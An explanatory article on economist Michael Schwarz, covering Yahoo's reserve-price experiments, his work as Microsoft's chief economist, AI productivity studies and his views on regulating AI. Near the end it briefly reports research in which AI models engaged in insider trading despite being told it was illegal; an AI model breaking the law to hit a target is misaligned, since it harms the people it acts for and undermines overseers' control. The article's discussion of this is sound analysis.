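Advertisers pay more when reserves rise, including those who bid far above the minimum. *Optimal Auction Design in a Multi-unit Environment*, an earlier version of Edelman and Schwarz's paper, gives an example with two positions that get 300 and 200 clicks an hour. A click is worth $1 to advertiser A and 70 cents to B. With a reserve of 10 cents, B bids 30 cents and pays $20 an hour for the lower position, and A pays $90 an hour for the upper one.

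If the reserve rises to 40 cents, B has to pay $80 an hour to stay where it is. The upper position becomes more attractive by comparison, so B raises its bid to 50 cents, and A's bill goes up to $150. Each advertiser pays $60 more, although only B was paying the minimum. In their later paper, Edelman and Schwarz proved in general that when the reserve rises, every advertiser that stays in the auction pays the same extra amount in total.

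If no advertisers drop out, the increase only moves money from advertisers to the search company. If some do, clicks that were worth something to them disappear. In the earlier version's simulations with five advertisers, the best reserve raised revenue by 68 per cent compared with no reserve and cut advertisers' combined surplus by 59 per cent. In the Yahoo experiment, the average page showed 0.91 fewer ads.

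According to Kee's *Yahoo To Implement Minimum Bid Changes* (2008), Yahoo started replacing the 10-cent minimum bid in the United States in April 2008. Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo Jacks Up Advertisers Minimum By 2-4X Overnight* (2008) reported that within days some advertisers were complaining on web forums that their minimum bids had risen two- to fourfold. These first complaints must concern other keywords, since those in the experiment still had a 10-cent reserve in May. The experiment was one of several in the same project.

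In November, Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo Raising Minimum Bids for Search Ads?* (2008) described a few advertisers who were moving half or all of their Yahoo budgets elsewhere. Their angry forum posts are weak evidence about advertisers in general, but a one-month experiment could miss such losses. If advertisers leave slowly, the long-run gain is smaller than the gain in August 2008. Search Engine Roundtable's *Yahoo Search Marketing Lowering Minimum Bids For Many* (2009) reported that Yahoo lowered some minimums in February 2009, which brought inactive keywords back into its auctions.

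### A later test in display advertising

Hana Choi and Carl Mela ran a field experiment on reserve prices for display advertising, where a website auctions the space on a page each time someone opens it. In *Optimizing Reserve Prices in Display Advertising Auctions*, they found that setting reserves raised a large publisher's revenue by 35 per cent. That is about 13 times the gain at Yahoo, but Choi and Mela compared their reserves with no reserve at all, while Yahoo already had a 10-cent minimum that captured part of the possible gain.

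Choi and Mela also found that advertisers raised their bids when the reserve went up, which Choi and Mela (2018) had already reported in a draft, *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*. Standard theory doesn't predict this, because in a simple second-price auction a bidder's best bid is its true value whatever the reserve. They explain that a campaign needs to reach a minimum number of people, so an advertiser that starts losing auctions has to bid more to make up the shortfall. Reserves that took this into account earned the publisher a further nine percentage points of revenue.

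## Google, Microsoft and public statements on AI

At Google, Schwarz moved from advertising to ride sharing. He led the team that built Waze Carpool, a marketplace for shared rides run by Waze, Google's navigation app. Such a marketplace has to match drivers and passengers who are going the same way at the same time, at a price that suits both. According to Microsoft's biography, Schwarz then became chief scientist of Waze and later chief economist of Google Cloud, which rents out computing power. Of his jobs at Google, the cloud role was the closest to his next one at Microsoft, which also has a large cloud business, Azure.

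### The Office of the Chief Economist

Microsoft created the post of chief economist in 2014 for Preston McAfee, who had worked with Schwarz at Yahoo and had also moved to Google. GeekWire quoted Harry Shum, the executive who announced the appointment, as saying Microsoft wanted to "make fewer decisions on intuition". McAfee's duties included working on new business models and marketplaces for advertising and apps, and helping with government relations. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Hires Former Google Exec as Chief Economist* (2014) reported that he would also work closely with the chief financial officer. Schwarz succeeded him around the end of 2017.

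The title of chief economist is slightly misleading. Microsoft's *Upskilling for the digital revolution* explains that most chief economists at large companies forecast national output and inflation, while McAfee studied how individuals and firms behave. Schwarz's Office of the Chief Economist continued McAfee's kind of work. Its three main tasks were forecasting demand, setting prices and discounts, and designing markets.

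Forecasting matters most for the cloud business, which has to install servers before customers ask for them. Suppose, for illustration, that a server earns $3 a day when rented and loses $1 a day when idle. One more server is then worth installing if the chance that somebody will need it is above 25 per cent. The company should therefore have more servers than it needs on a typical day. How many more depends on how uncertain demand is, so the forecasters have to estimate how far demand might stray from their best guess, as well as the best guess itself.

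The pricing work covers Azure, Windows and Surface computers. The market design work includes Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which sells advertising and so poses problems similar to those Schwarz worked on at Yahoo. The office also advises on antitrust and zero-carbon energy, helps sales staff deal with governments and large customers, and has a say in hiring and evaluating economists elsewhere in the company. On Microsoft's page about its economists, Schwarz calls economics "an engineering discipline" that can give rigorous answers to business questions. Microsoft describes the results only in general terms, whereas Ostrovsky and Schwarz published detailed figures on Yahoo's reserve prices.

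### Measuring what AI does to work

Generative AI changed what the office worked on. In the keynote at the Atlanta Fed's conference in May 2025, Schwarz said he had worked entirely on topics such as pricing and business models until AI "hijacked my life". His team then began measuring how much AI raised productivity, using laboratory experiments, field experiments and telemetry, the automatic records of how people use software. The earlier work also continued. According to Microsoft, Lars Roemheld, who leads the office's data science, lists among his work both experiments on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and changing the price of AI computing as demand changes.

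Schwarz told the Atlanta audience that his team's studies had found productivity gains for software engineers ranging from low double digits to more than 50 per cent. He said office workers who adopted Copilot spent 2 per cent less time reading email, and customer service agents with their own version of Copilot improved by low double digits on most measures, including the time it took to deal with a request. The customer service study was about a year old, and Schwarz thought the software had probably become significantly better since. All three results come from much weaker systems than those in use at the end of 2026.

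Schwarz insisted that the wide range for software engineers came from real differences in circumstances rather than from measurement error. One possible difference is whether a study measures a single task or a whole job. If an engineer spends 30 per cent of the week writing code and AI halves the time this takes, output per hour on that task doubles. But the whole week's work still takes 85 per cent as long as before, so output per hour over the whole job rises by only about 18 per cent. Schwarz gave no study titles, sample sizes or margins of error in the talk, so it is hard to tell how much of the range this difference explains.

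Schwarz said that the small amount of time saved on email could by itself pay for Copilot, which cost companies $30 a month per person. This is plausible for some workers. If a person's time is worth $50 an hour, a 2 per cent saving covers the cost once they spend 30 hours a month reading email, or about seven hours a week. For people who read less email or earn less, Copilot has to save time on other tasks too.

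Schwarz found that the saving came from summaries of long email threads. Someone returning to 50 messages could ask for a summary, see that nothing in them mattered and delete them all. The figure came from comparing the time people spent on email before and after they adopted Copilot. Such a comparison can mislead if people adopt the software when their workload is changing anyway, such as after a busy season. The Yahoo experiment had a control group to deal with this problem, but Schwarz did not mention one for the email figure.

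Schwarz was more interested in how unevenly people used the software. In an early trial with Microsoft's customers, a significant share of the employees who received Copilot used it perhaps once in the first two weeks. He compared this to buying running shoes and leaving them in the cupboard, which does nothing for fitness. Uneven use can make an average misleading. If 40 per cent of employees ignore the software and the rest save 5 per cent of their time, the average saving is 3 per cent, which isn't accurate for either group.

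Schwarz attributed much of the difference between companies to their leaders, who could encourage and train employees. He expected the largest gains to come when companies rebuilt their procedures around AI instead of adding a tool to the old ones. He predicted that companies that started learning early would then take market share from the others, as had happened with the internet. The figures in the talk measure how individual workers performed with the software, so they provide little evidence for or against this prediction.

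At the World Economic Forum's Growth Summit in Geneva in May 2023, Schwarz called people who worried about AI taking jobs "paranoid". "If we play it right, we'll all be better off," he said (Whiting, 2023, *Growth Summit 2023*). He argued that AI would let people produce more with less work and fewer resources. However, total output can grow while the people whose work AI replaces lose out. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google, said the same week that AI "takes away the drudge work" and might take away more than that.

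In 2025 the Atlanta audience's most popular question was how AI was changing Microsoft's own demand for labour. Schwarz answered that the company's service department had made significant savings and had moved some people to other work. He said there was usually a good use for workers freed up by AI, though "not 100 percent of the time". This answer was more guarded than the one he gave in Geneva. Microsoft had repeated rounds of layoffs in 2025 despite strong financial results, according to Redmondmag's *Nadella Brings Back Key Strategist To Steer Microsoft’s AI Economic Overhaul*, but that alone does not show that AI caused the layoffs.

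### AI and the stock market

Schwarz spent much of the Atlanta talk on financial markets, though he said he was no expert on them. He expected AI to help some traders react to news faster than others and make fortunes, with no benefit to the economy as a whole. The economist Eric Budish has proposed holding trades at intervals instead of continuously. If a market traded only every ten minutes, Schwarz pointed out, nobody would gain by being 20 milliseconds faster. Market rules determine whether speed is worth paying for, as they did with the bidding robots on GoTo.

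Schwarz thought AI could do more good by spreading risk. A company's sole owner may turn down a risky project that would be worthwhile on average, because failure would be ruinous. Selling shares to the public solves this, but outsiders will buy them only if analysts and auditors can follow the company, which is expensive. If AI makes that cheaper, smaller businesses could sell shares. His example was a landlord with 200 apartments. AI would also make it easier for large companies to keep track of many lines of business, and so to buy small companies. He was therefore confident that publicly traded companies would make up more of the economy, but not that they would become smaller on average.

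### When to regulate AI

Schwarz made his best-known statement on AI at the same Geneva summit, in a panel on generative AI on 3 May 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023) led with his warning that AI would do real damage in the wrong hands. He worried more about spammers and people trying to manipulate elections than about job losses, because breaking things is easier than building them. He said governments clearly had to regulate AI, but should wait for "meaningful harm that is actually happening".

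The moderator, CNN anchor Zain Asher, asked Schwarz whether he really meant waiting for harm before regulating. He said yes, because nobody could predict where the problems would be. He compared AI to cars, saying that governments had rightly begun to require driving licences only after dozens of people had died in accidents. If they had done so when there were two cars on the road, he said, they would have got the rules badly wrong. The Sociable, an outlet critical of the Forum, quotes the exchange at length in *‘We shouldn’t regulate AI until we see meaningful harm’*.

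Schwarz argued that some harm must occur before AI is regulated, so that lawmakers can see what the real problem is, and that a rule is justified only if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits it prevents. A rule that averts $1,000 of harm and blocks $1 million of benefits fails this second test. He set a very low bar for the first, asking whether anybody had yet suffered even $1,000 of damage. Since he was confident that AI would cause real damage, he must have expected it to pass that bar. The case for a rule would then depend mainly on the comparison of harms and benefits, which makes his position less extreme than the headlines suggested.

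Waiting is a problem because some harms cannot be undone. Early car accidents were terrible for the people in them, but each was small relative to society as a whole, and lawmakers learned something from each one. Waiting is a good policy for dangers of that kind, but not if the first serious accident could be a catastrophe, because lawmakers would learn from it too late.

The two parts of Schwarz's argument can then conflict. Suppose a rule would cost $1 million in lost benefits and remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster. It would prevent $10 million of harm on average, so it easily passes the cost-benefit test. But no disaster has happened yet, so under the first part of the argument, regulation should wait. An economist who takes expected costs seriously has to give up one of the two parts in such a case.

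Schwarz could answer that the one-in-a-thousand figure is a guess. If nobody knows what form the harm will take, a rule may block useful products and miss the real danger. This is a fair objection to detailed rules written early, but a weaker one to precautions that do not require predicting the exact harm, such as requiring a way to shut a system down. Trial and error had worked well for Schwarz at Yahoo, which could lower a reserve price that turned out to be too high. A policy of waiting for harm assumes that mistakes with AI will be about as easy to reverse.

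Later that month, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took a different line. He called for a new government agency and rules for advanced models similar to those requiring banks to guard against fraud, as Kahn (2023) reports in *Microsoft: Advanced A.I. models need government regulation*. In June, he told Pitchers (2023), in *Microsoft chief says AI is 'not an existential risk' to mankind*, that he wanted "safety brakes" to keep AI under human control. Smith shared Schwarz's optimism about the technology but wanted safeguards in place before any harm occurred. When Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft’s chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be ‘used by bad actors’*, asked Microsoft about the panel, a spokesperson said only that the company was optimistic about AI and believed in using it responsibly.

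### When to hand a task to AI

Two years later, an audience in Atlanta asked Schwarz about AI agents, which take actions on a person's behalf. He said people should hand a task to an agent only if they are certain it does the job better and more safely than "a better-than-average human" who would normally do it. He thought approving routine expense claims could already meet that standard, because many managers approve them without looking.

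Under this test, organisations should wait for evidence that AI is safe before using it, whereas the advice in the Geneva statement was for lawmakers to wait for evidence of harm before making a rule. The two are compatible because they are advice to different groups. But without a law, a company in a hurry can ignore the test.

The test is also harder to apply than it sounds. An AI system could make fewer mistakes than a good employee but worse ones, leaving it unclear which is safer. A flaw in a system that handles all of a company's claims can also let through every bad claim of a certain kind, while a careless manager would approve only a few.

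One source of mistakes is hallucination, in which a model produces false statements, such as a reference to an article that doesn't exist. Schwarz described an experiment in which computer scientists at Microsoft Research reduced hallucinations without a new model. They asked a model the same question several times, had it choose the best five of ten answers, and had it combine those five into one. The combined answer contained significantly fewer hallucinations, though far from none, and took about ten times as much computing.

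Schwarz asked the audience who would pay $300 a month instead of $30 to halve the number of hallucinations. When someone asked how common they were to begin with, he said it depended on the questions. Whether the higher price is worth paying depends on that rate. If a person asks 100 questions a month and gets ten false answers, the extra $270 removes five of them, at $54 each. If only one answer in 100 is false, removing an error costs $540. Schwarz expected the price to fall quickly and hallucinations to become rare, much as car breakdowns did. He said early cars needed an hour of repairs for every ten hours of driving.

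People stop paying attention to a machine that almost never fails, and they lose the skill to take over when it does. Schwarz thought that other industries had found workable ways to deal with this. Airlines make pilots keep up their training even though autopilots do most of the flying. Airport security officers may never encounter a real bomb in their careers, so the American security agency sends its own people through with fake ones to test whether the officers notice. Companies could test the people who supervise AI in the same way.

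He was less convincing on misconduct. When asked about research in which AI models engaged in insider trading despite being told it was illegal, Schwarz compared them to a runner who accidentally steps on the grass while trying to go fast, not one who takes drugs. He thought the models had balanced conflicting goals badly. He had not expected the question and gave no evidence for this interpretation. Even if he is right, a system that breaks the law whenever it conflicts with its target would fail his own test for handing over a task.

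### Whether Schwarz has left Microsoft

It is unclear whether Schwarz is still at Microsoft. In September 2026 the company's website named him as chief economist, both in his biography and on a page about its economists. The biography is undated and could be out of date. The other page lists staff who received their doctorates in 2025, so it was last edited in that year or later. There is no known announcement of a departure, a successor or a new job.

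In November 2025 Microsoft made Rolf Harms, a long-serving strategist, its adviser on AI economics. Redmondmag reported that he would advise on how AI should change the company's spending, prices and products. This overlaps with the work of Schwarz's office, but Harms did not take the title of chief economist.

Frank Nagle's title is easier to confuse with Schwarz's. micro1 called Nagle "Chief Economist at Microsoft" in *Decoding the Economics of AI*, a notice for an online event in September 2026. Microsoft calls him its chief AI economist and places the post in its AI Economy Institute, an internal think tank that studies how AI affects work and education. micro1 probably shortened the title.
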